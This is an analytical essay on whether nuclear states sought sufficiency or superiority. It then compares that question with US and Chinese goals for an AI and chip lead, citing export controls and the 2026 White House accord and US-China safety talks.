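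China's generals may also have had little chance to ask for more. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's political campaign of 1966 to 1976, paralysed military research. By 1969 the authorised staff of the Academy of Military Sciences had fallen from about 1,000 to 300. Weapons scientists turned Mao's general remarks into procurement plans, while the army treated its missile branch, the Second Artillery, as a technical service that looked after the weapons. It seems to have produced no systematic study of how to use them until the mid-1980s.

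When Chinese strategists began to debate nuclear strategy more freely, some argued for "limited deterrence", which would have required forces able to fight a nuclear war at several levels. China's leaders rejected the idea. Fravel and Medeiros think the debate shows how Chinese strategy might have changed if the army had been more influential. The US Air Force had such influence and asked for thousands of missiles. But British and French officers took part in nuclear planning and both countries' forces stayed small, so keeping the military out of strategy helps to limit a force but is not essential.

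None of the three countries could hope to disarm the Soviet Union, which eventually had about 1,400 silos, plus submarines. At American hit rates, disarming it would have taken thousands of arriving warheads. Nobody could have presented Britain's 48 warheads at sea or China's four long-range missiles as a way to limit damage from a Soviet attack, so nobody had a reason to add a target for every new Soviet silo. The United States was far enough ahead in the early 1960s to at least imagine disarming the Soviet Union.

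I think hopelessness is the best single explanation for why their goals stayed limited, but it doesn't explain why they stopped at different numbers, or why China accepted so much risk for so long. Mao's and Deng's beliefs explain that better. The evidence for those beliefs has limits, since leaders who can build only a few weapons have an incentive to say a few are enough. Mao's most famous remark, that nobody could bomb his cities once he had six atomic bombs, comes from Richard Nixon's memoirs, which report what Mao told the French writer André Malraux. But Deng's successors kept the same policy when they could afford to change it, which suggests the beliefs were sincere.

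### The superpowers cut their forces

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress in February 1986 that military forces should stay within the limits of "reasonable sufficiency". People in Moscow disagreed about what he meant. Some civilian analysts argued that the Soviet Union could safely cut its forces without waiting for the United States, because a retaliatory force did not have to match the other side's. Senior officers accepted the phrase but said that sufficiency depended on what forces the United States and NATO had, which made it mean parity again.

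Gorbachev's early decisions were closer to the civilians' view. He had tried to make nuclear cuts conditional on limits to President Reagan's planned missile defence, but in February 1987 he dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles. In December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, terms that a government would not have accepted if it insisted on matching its rival missile for missile.

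The treaty also required each side to know what the other was keeping. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that this was difficult partly because the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I. It limited each country to 1,600 missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads, under counting rules that understated the number on bombers. It also halved the number of SS-18s, the large Soviet missiles that had raised fears of a "window of vulnerability".

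The quickest cuts came without a treaty. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control the thousands of Soviet battlefield weapons. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical weapons off its ships. He also took the bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later.

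The American stockpile fell from 23,368 warheads in 1985 to about 10,600 in 2000 and 3,700 in 2023. The world total fell 83 percent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026. I don't think these reductions show that the argument for sufficiency won.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that it did, because the rivalry was still going on in 1987 and Gorbachev's beliefs clearly mattered. But most of the cuts came later, when the Soviet Union was collapsing, its successor could not afford the old force, and many of the targets in Eastern Europe were in countries that wanted to join the West. The later treaties also set equal limits for both countries. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, still far more than Britain or France thought necessary. The United States also continued to aim many of its weapons at Russian nuclear forces.

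Missile defence hindered arms control even in this friendlier period. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never took effect. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

### The small forces are growing

In 2010 Fravel and Medeiros saw little evidence that China planned to go beyond 500 warheads. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons might strongly pressure China to expand its arsenal. A summary of their study, Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, still predicted that a dramatic increase was unlikely. China now has about 620 warheads. News.at's *Nuklearwaffenbestände nehmen laut SIPRI-Bericht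 weltweit zu* (2026) reports that China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, and that by 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States.

The increase could be consistent with Deng's original goal. Suppose China wants T warheads to reach the United States after an American attack. If a share s of its force survives and the defence stops I warheads, it needs

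N = (T + I)/s.

The table uses T = 20 only as an illustration. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and the last row shows the effect of a much larger defence.

| American interceptors | Warheads needed if half survive | Warheads needed if a tenth survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 200 |
| 44 | 128 | 640 |
| 500 | 1,040 | 5,200 |

This assumes that every interceptor works and China uses no decoys, so it exaggerates the defence's effect. But Chinese planners have a reason to consider the last row because of President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defence, which could cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to News.at.

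Chinese officials still say they keep the force at the minimum level national security requires. Deng had allowed for a larger force in 1981, when he said, "We will have more if they have more." But the timing of China's rapid build-up gives some reason to doubt the officials' claim. The United States began to deploy its missile interceptors in 2004 and had most of them by 2010, and the build-up came about a decade later. In 2021 satellite photographs showed that China was building some 300 new silos, although it had earlier planned to protect its force more through mobile missiles and concealment. China may now also want a larger force to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan.

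France announced its own warhead increase, the first since 1992, on 2 March 2026. President Emmanuel Macron said at the Île Longue submarine base that he had ordered the increase and that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. CNews' *Nouvelles têtes nucléaires, sous-marins, missiles, partenariat européen* (2026) reports that he denied entering an arms race and defended a "strategy of asymmetry", in which any attacker must expect damage it could not recover from.

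The Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* calls the increase in France's arsenal a significant departure from sufficiency. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity* disagrees, saying that France sizes its arsenal by the damage it must be able to inflict, not by what other countries own. This principle allows a larger force if fewer warheads would get through Russian defences, a concern the Atlantic Council also mentions. But France now also wants to do more to protect its European partners, which is more demanding than protecting France alone, and may temporarily station nuclear-armed aircraft in their countries.

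Britain had already dropped its 2010 plan to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260, citing new technological and doctrinal threats, and stopped publishing how many warheads were operational. SIPRI expects the stockpile to grow, according to Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy* (2026).

All three governments say they still want only enough, and the increases Britain and France plan are small by Cold War standards. But none of their caps has proved fixed. Each can rise when a rival improves its defences or its ability to find and destroy weapons, or when the government gives its force a harder job. Rivals will now have less information to tell a modest British or French increase from a large one.

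The two largest arsenals also lost their caps when New START expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but Russia and the United States reached no binding agreement to do so. Russia now has about 5,420 warheads and the United States 5,042, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement, and neither country inspects the other's arsenal. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), researchers expect the world total to start rising in the coming years, for the first time since the end of the Cold War, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while nuclear states deploy new ones faster.

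## Was the pursuit of superiority a mistake, a product of politics, or rational?

By the late 1960s both superpowers had large forces that could retaliate after a surprise attack, yet they kept adding warheads and improving accuracy for two more decades. Scholars have explained this as a mistake about what nuclear weapons can do, as a result of pressure from armed services and politicians, or as a reasonable attempt to gain an advantage worth having. Each explanation implies that a state would stop for a different reason. Leaders might correct a mistake once they understood it, and a strong president might overrule a service that wanted more missiles. But if an advantage is worth having, a government should stop only when it can no longer gain one.

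### The nuclear revolution

The American political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser argued that pursuing superiority was a mistake. Their view is called the theory of the nuclear revolution, after a 1989 book by Jervis. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a stronger army kept its own people safe. Nuclear weapons changed this, because a country that is losing a war can still destroy the winner's cities. Once both countries have forces that can survive an attack, being stronger protects neither of them, and Waltz thought it pointless to compare the two forces. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarizes the theory as saying that the nuclear balance has no meaningful effect on how disputes between nuclear states turn out. According to the theory, the side that cares more about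 the issue should usually get its way.

The theory fits China's long acceptance of a small force well, but not the superpowers' behaviour. Jervis attributed that behaviour to leaders who kept thinking about nuclear weapons as if they were conventional ones, which is hard to believe of everyone involved. Harold Brown, for example, still argued that the United States should care about relative losses three years after he had received the 1964 studies of how little a damage-limiting programme might achieve.

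Defenders of the theory can answer that nobody found a use for the extra weapons. Leitenberg describes how Richard Garwin, Bernard Brodie, McGeorge Bundy and others disagreed with Paul Nitze over the vulnerability of American missiles. They held that a counterforce attack would fail, and that even if one succeeded, the attacker could not assume that the victim would not retaliate. Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 models of a superpower nuclear exchange and found that estimates of how well such an attack would work varied enormously. Nobody knew how reliable or accurate missiles would be when hundreds flew at once.

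This uncertainty should discourage a leader from attacking, but it also leads cautious planners like McNamara's to buy more weapons. The theory is therefore better at explaining why neither superpower attacked than why both kept building weapons.

### Pressure at home

*The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the American combination of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines grew out of competition between the services, and that the strategic arguments for it came later. Between 1954 and 1960 the Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33 to 45 percent, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 percent. To win money back, both needed a larger part in deterring the Soviet Union. The Navy offered finite deterrence, which required submarines, and the Army offered "flexible response",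 which above all required more troops in Europe.

The Air Force's conduct supports this account. When analysts warned that its bombers were vulnerable on the ground, the Strategic Air Command resisted putting them in hardened shelters and preferred to buy more bombers. Its leaders had a military argument, since larger weapons could destroy the shelters and an attack would wreck the runways anyway. But they also opposed any strategy of limited nuclear attack until about 1960, arguing that restraint would give the enemy the initiative. They began to support sparing cities once the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles threatened their mission. These missiles were less accurate than land missiles, so a strategy of attacking military targets gave the Air Force work that the Navy could not do.

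Elections added to the pressure. A "bomber gap" had alarmed Congress in 1954 and 1955, before there was talk of a missile gap. Photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that even the sceptics had overestimated Soviet bomber production. But the flights were secret, so Eisenhower could not use the photographs to answer senators who accused him of falling behind. He agreed to a small spending increase that he did not want.

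Eisenhower also warned of the influence of the "military-industrial complex" in his 1961 farewell address. The clearest evidence of manufacturers getting their way comes from the Soviet Union, where the missile industry delivered weapons the armed forces had not requested. Habits inside the Soviet armed forces mattered too. Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, RAND analysts who influenced the later Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, thought the German invasion of 1941 had left the Soviets inclined to spend heavily on air defence and on nuclear weapons for use in Europe (National Institute for Public Policy [NIPP], 2024). A separate and powerful service ran the air defences, and the Ground Forces, which had little interest in intercontinental attack, at first controlled the strategic missiles.

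Domestic politics seems to explain which strategic weapons the United States bought better than it explains how much it spent on them. Pressure from the armed services and Congress was fairly constant, yet Wohlstetter showed that American spending on strategic forces fell for more than a decade after 1961. If politics did drive the build-up, a state would stop when its leader could enforce a limit, as McNamara did with 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

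Rivalry between the services did not always enlarge the force, either. Friedman and colleagues note that it produced the sharpest criticism of nuclear programmes, including the Navy's case for a small deterrent. Once the competition eased in the 1960s, the services stopped attacking each other's weapons and defended bombers, land-based missiles and submarines together. Friedman and colleagues want to restore the competition and keep only the submarines, which they estimate would save about $20 billion a year. Their history supports that proposal, but the bombers and land-based missiles may still be useful even if they were bought for bad reasons.

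### Was retaliation ever secure?

Two books published in 2020 reject the premise that both superpowers had a secure second-strike force. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that such a force is hard to build and easy to lose, so a prudent government keeps competing. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that American officials in the 1970s thought the nuclear balance could still shift, and that superior technology could shift it in their favor.

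Submarines are the hardest test for this view because they are supposed to be the safest place for a nuclear weapon, but Soviet ones often were not safe. The U.S. Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of hydrophones on the sea floor near the American coast and at the narrow passages between Soviet ports and the open ocean. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, according to CSBA's *Is America’s Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, American forces aimed to trail Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments and be ready to attack them. Early Soviet missiles also had a short range, so the submarines had to travel far from their bases to get within reach of their targets. Rule (2013), in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, quotes a Russian history that describes the time submarines up to the Yankee class had to spend in transit. These noisy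 boats passed the hydrophones on the way.

Green and Austin Long made the wider case in a 2015 article, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. They traced American efforts to find submarines and mobile land missiles with hydrophones, towed sonar arrays, intercepted radio signals and satellites. They concluded that intelligence for counterforce was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed". Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but predicts critics will object to how often the article relies on words such as "likely", "could have" and "suggestive".

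Even good tracking might not have been enough for a disarming attack, although the task was easier because the Soviet Union kept few of its missile submarines at sea. Suppose ten were at sea, each carrying 16 missiles, as a Yankee-class submarine did, and the United States had the same independent chance of sinking each one before it fired.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all ten | Average number of missiles left |
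|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 32 |
| 90% | 35% | 16 |
| 95% | 60% | 8 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.6 |

Even at 90 percent, an extraordinary performance, the United States would probably have lost several cities to submarines alone. That would settle the matter for Bundy. Lieber and Press can reply that losing several cities would be far better than losing a hundred, and that Soviet planners could not know whether the Americans' chance was 50 percent or 95 percent.

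Tracking also affects how many weapons each country needs. Let each Soviet weapon destroy a American weapons on average, and each American weapon destroy b Soviet ones. If both countries want exactly T weapons to survive an attack, they need

American force = T(1 + a)/(1 − ab)

Soviet force = T(1 + b)/(1 − ab).

Both countries can be satisfied as long as ab is less than one. If T is 100, a is 0.1 and b is 2, the United States needs about 138 weapons and the Soviet Union needs 375. The Soviet Union needs almost three times as many because its weapons are easier to find, even if it has no wish to be ahead. b can easily be greater than one, because a single torpedo can sink a submarine carrying 16 missiles. An observer who assumed that both forces were equally safe would see the larger Soviet force as a bid for superiority. A treaty with equal limits would leave the Soviet Union less secure.

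The American advantage did not last. From the mid-1970s, CSBA reports, the Soviet Union began making its submarines quieter after a spy ring led by John Walker revealed how easily the Americans could hear them. Longer-range missiles let the newer boats stay in "bastions", waters near home that Soviet ships and aircraft could defend. The US Navy announced in 1986 that its attack submarines would go into the bastions after them. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), it had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and they were vastly superior to the Soviet missile submarines.

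Guarding a bastion ties up ships, aircraft and attack submarines that a navy could use elsewhere. The United States may therefore have gained something from threatening Soviet missile submarines even if it could never have destroyed them all. This is a good argument for being better at finding submarines, but not for having more nuclear warheads.

Experts still disagree about whether retaliation is becoming less secure. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better accuracy and sensors endanger nuclear forces while arms control reduces the number of targets an attacker must destroy. If an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each weapon, about 100 weapons in a force of 1,000 survive. In a force of 20, about two survive, and there is a 12 percent chance that none do. Stefanick expects missile submarines to stay secure for at least another 20 years. Submarines have become so quiet that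 they occasionally collide underwater. A country can also place new sensors more easily in its own waters, where they help protect its submarines, than off a distant enemy's coast. If he is right, low limits on nuclear weapons are much less dangerous for a country that keeps its weapons at sea.

### Did the side with more warheads win?

If superiority was useful, it should have helped countries in crises. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* tested related claims and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

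Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, treats a crisis as a contest in taking risks. In a simplified version of his argument, a state gains S if it wins the dispute and nothing if it concedes, and it loses C if there is a nuclear war. It should stand firm when the risk of war, p, satisfies

(1 − p)S − pC > 0, or p < S/(S + C).

If war would cost 99 times what the dispute is worth, the state should accept a risk of up to 1 percent. If superiority halves the cost of war, it should accept about 2 percent and can outlast an opponent who will accept only 1 percent. Doubling the value of the dispute has the same effect. Advocates of the nuclear revolution expect the stakes to matter more because they vary enormously between disputes, while few nuclear forces could halve the damage from a war.

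In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that compellent threats, which demand that another state change its behaviour, work best when the challenger could seize what it wants or carry out the threat without much harm to its own interests. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things, and using them would severely damage the challenger's interests.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
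|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 pairings of nuclear states in crises, 1946–2001, each counted once per side | More than 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | The side with more warheads and the side with fewer | Challengers with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success | The state achieved its basic goals | The target gave in to the demand |
| Finding | The side with more warheads won more often | Nuclear states' threats succeeded no more often |

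Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. A state can win a crisis in Kroenig's data by keeping what it already has, without making a demand. Most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study were against states without nuclear weapons, so it offers little evidence about whether 3,000 warheads give an advantage over 1,000. Still, if a large nuclear advantage gave a state much bargaining power, one would expect to see it against states that had no nuclear weapons. Supporters of nuclear coercion sometimes answer that the weapons add pressure even when nobody mentions them. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, acknowledges that states have rarely backed demands with explicit nuclear threats. That is a reason to count all the demands nuclear states make, as their study does, and not only the explicitly nuclear ones.

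Kroenig's result is also fragile. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev 2013), a draft paper from Harvard, reran his analysis. His data have 52 rows, two for each of 26 pairings, and the two rows are not independent because one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. His program was supposed to group the rows by pairing, but a coding error produced only 17 groups, which made the result look more certain than it was.

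| Analysis of Kroenig's original data | p-value for superiority |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.003 |
| With the groups corrected | 0.039 |
| With a stricter adjustment for the small sample | 0.072 |

The last figure narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is weak evidence for superiority rather than evidence against it. Higgins and colleagues then challenged how Kroenig had classified several crises. He had included France in the 1961 Berlin crisis, though they point out that it had no usable nuclear weapons until 1964. He had counted the 1969 border clash between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, although most historians call it a stalemate and Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. In simulations, giving their proposed changes just a 5 percent chance of being right was enough to push the p-value above 0.10, but it was already 0.072, so only a small increase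 was needed.

Their more serious objection is that the side with more nuclear weapons was also stronger in conventional forces in every crisis except those over Angola and Afghanistan. A statistical model can separate the two advantages only by making assumptions about crises that never happened. When Higgins and colleagues changed how the model measured conventional strength, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.38.

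They found a more consistent link between winning and having an assured second strike. This fits the view that a state gains from reaching a threshold but gains little from going beyond it. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this finding, which comes from the same small set of crises. Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. It also uses 52 observations, so it adds little independent evidence.

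Warhead counts are also a flawed measure of superiority. Kroenig (2013), part of an online debate with Sechser and Fuhrmann, describes superiority as an advantage in the size of a state's arsenal, but his theory depends on how much damage a state would suffer in a war. By Henry Kissinger's figures, the Soviet Union had 60 to 70 strategic weapons during the Cuban missile crisis, against about 2,000 American ones. If an American attack destroyed 90 percent of them, six or seven would remain. In 1973 the United States still had more than four times as many strategic weapons as the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles, but the same success rate would have left 160 Soviet missiles. The large American lead had lost most of its value for limiting damage. The argument that superiority was rational is therefore much more persuasive for 1962 than for the following decade.

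Another difficulty is that states choose which crises to enter. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) argues that states weigh their interests and military strength before making or resisting a threat, so those still in a crisis as it escalates are likely to be similar in commitment and capability. A weaker state that gives way early may never appear in the data as a loser, so superiority could matter without affecting the recorded outcomes. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tests part of this possibility by examining whether opponents start fewer crises with superior states. Its results, which hold for several measures of the nuclear balance, cast doubt on the case for competition.

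*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow different logics, so a statistical result depends on which crises a researcher includes and how he classifies them. This may explain why the studies keep disagreeing. Superiority may have mattered in the Cuban missile crisis but not in a border clash seven years later, and an average over 26 cases could easily hide the difference.

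### When could a state accept a cap?

The three explanations imply different conditions for accepting a fixed limit on nuclear forces. If the pursuit of superiority was a mistake, a secure retaliatory force should be enough, and small errors in counting the rival's weapons should not matter. If superiority can be useful, the limit must also remain safe as technology changes, and each side must be able to detect the other's attempt to get ahead. If domestic politics drove the pursuit, publishing weapons counts would help, because an opposition politician would find it harder to campaign on a "gap" that the figures disproved.

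Allies are harder to satisfy. Lieber and Press argue in their book that deterring a conventional attack can require much more than deterring a nuclear one. Friedman and colleagues think that keeping the Soviet army out of Western Europe was never that hard and did not require the ability to disarm the Soviet Union. Even an ally's exaggerated fears can matter, because its protector may add weapons to calm them.

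| Condition for a cap | If superiority was a mistake | If politics drove it | If advantage could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra capability stops helping | Supports | – | Supports |
| The state's own force survives attack | Supports | – | Supports |
| The state can count its rival's force | – | Supports in part | Supports |
| Allies feel protected | – | Supports in part | Supports |
| Leaders can hold services, firms and legislators to the number | – | Supports | – |

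## Do governments now state a limit to the AI advantage they seek?

As in the nuclear debate, a government that wants an advantage in AI could have a threshold goal (systems good enough for a stated purpose), a relative goal (a lead of a stated size) or an open-ended goal (the largest lead it can get). Until 2022 the United States had a relative goal for computer chips, on which AI depends, and officials could say roughly how large a lead they wanted. The main American statements since then give no such figure.

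### From two generations to the largest possible lead

Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run AI models, so the United States restricts which chips China can buy. American policy used to follow what Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale", with the country needing to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". In a September speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he abandoned that standard. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, which do a computer's calculations and store its data.

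The old goal was a lead of about two generations, and an official could check whether the country was meeting it. The new goal is the largest possible lead, so no fixed margin is enough to meet it. Suppose the best American chips advance from a fifth generation to an eighth. On a sliding scale, the United States could let China move from third-generation chips to sixth-generation ones and still lead by two generations. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would hold China at the third generation or lower, and the gap would grow to at least five generations.

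Sullivan was talking about chips, not AI models, though he listed AI among the computing technologies in which leadership was "a national security imperative". He had two reasons for the change. The United States faced a competitor, evidently China, that was determined to overtake it and would spend almost without limit to do so. The restrictions on Russia that year had also shown that export controls could weaken a rival's army as well as protect an American lead. If weakening a rival is valuable in itself, there is no particular reason to stop at a two-generation lead.

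In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan summed up the Biden administration's approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively so that it did not become a conflict. This approach limited how the two countries competed but set no limit on the lead the United States wanted.

### A finish line and a race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a goal closer to a threshold. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". In principle, the United States and China could both build such a system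 and both be satisfied.

But the commission wanted the United States to race to AGI, and only one country can get there first. Reaching AGI also might not end the competition. The original Manhattan Project reached its goal in 1945, when no other country had a bomb, and five years later the United States had about 300. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* notes that the commission's report described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. The commission can only advise, so its recommendation is weaker evidence of American aims than a presidential policy.

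*America's AI Action Plan*, which President Donald Trump's administration published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in technology. This goal is relative, but the plan does not specify how large the lead must be. The goal is also unusually hard to meet, because China could deny the United States "unchallenged" dominance by competing seriously, even if it stayed well behind.

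Trump has sometimes sounded content with the current US lead. "We're leading now China substantially in AI. And we're gonna keep it that way," he said in July 2026, according to IANS's *US Ahead of China in AI* (2026). By September he was describing the contest as all or nothing. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins." Later that month he said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. The exact wording of offhand remarks doesn't deserve much weight, but someone who believes the contest is all or nothing has reason to worry whenever the lead shrinks.

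China has stated relative goals too. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a position only one country can hold. President Xi Jinping's recent public message to Washington has been about safety. In November 2026 he told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. Both countries can meet that goal at once, but it doesn't replace the 2030 goal, since a country can want its AI systems to be both under control and the best.

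### Chip sales as a measure of the lead

Export policy may be a better guide than speeches, because the government has to decide which chips China can have. In 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier controls. He later agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. At first sight, this looks like a return to the sliding scale, since the United States withheld its newest chips while allowing sales of older ones.

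The limit rose once, from the H20 to the H200, but a sliding scale meant to keep the gap fixed would raise it again whenever American chips improved. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited this to Trump's "very firm line". If the limit stays at the H200, the gap will widen as American chips improve.

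China had also ordered few H200s. Bessent thought this was because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" in doing so. If he is right, the size of the lead depends more on how quickly Chinese manufacturers improve than on what Nvidia may sell, and the American limit affects it less than it seems to.

That same month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), also issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls on American chips by renting computing power in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule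 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

The exact number in the rule isn't a threshold goal for the United States, because American companies can keep adding chips while the amount a Chinese company can rent without triggering the rule stays the same. The limit applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts from several unconnected centres.

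These limits don't show that the government carefully chose how large a lead to seek. BIS names two aims, keeping sensitive technology from rivals and getting the world to adopt American technology, and selling chips abroad helps the second but somewhat undermines the first. Officials also disagreed about the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, takes as a sign of a split between agencies. Diplomacy mattered too. Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on one of Nvidia's customers to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The limit on chips may therefore be a compromise among several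 interests, as McNamara's figure of 1,000 Minuteman missiles was.

### What the agreements of 2026 limit

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text at length. Each company promises internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Each also promises a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process.

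A company could keep all four promises while building a system of any capability at any speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An auditor who found a serious fault might delay a model, but the accord is voluntary and, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out, nobody can enforce it in court.

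The government has followed up on both the safeguards and the lead. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to appoint their internal teams and auditors by the end of 2026, and that a committee to oversee them is due to meet by the end of January 2027. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal work so that America continues to lead. The article adds that Trump does not share the fear of losing control of AI and maintains that nobody can slow its development.

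Trump and Xi also agreed at the White House in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before their next meeting, Bessent said that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He described the purpose as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

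In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. That purpose could help someone estimate how large the lead needs to be, but he gave no figure. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

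So far the dialogue is closer to the crisis hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to SALT. The talks may make an accident less dangerous, and the military pledge rules out one use of AI, but neither country has agreed to own less of anything.

### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal for restraint in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly supported him.

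Slowing down is a different commitment from accepting a smaller lead or a limit on the final aim. If the United States and China both slowed by half, the leader would stay ahead. The United States could also let its lead shrink without slowing down, by selling China better chips. And both countries could promise never to build systems beyond some level of capability, yet still race to reach it.

Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he does not want a smaller lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes passages in which he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", to provide "breathing room". The first phrase is nearly Sullivan's, but Amodei wants the lead in order to have time for safety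 work. That purpose implies a threshold, since the lead would be large enough once it covered the delay that safety work required.

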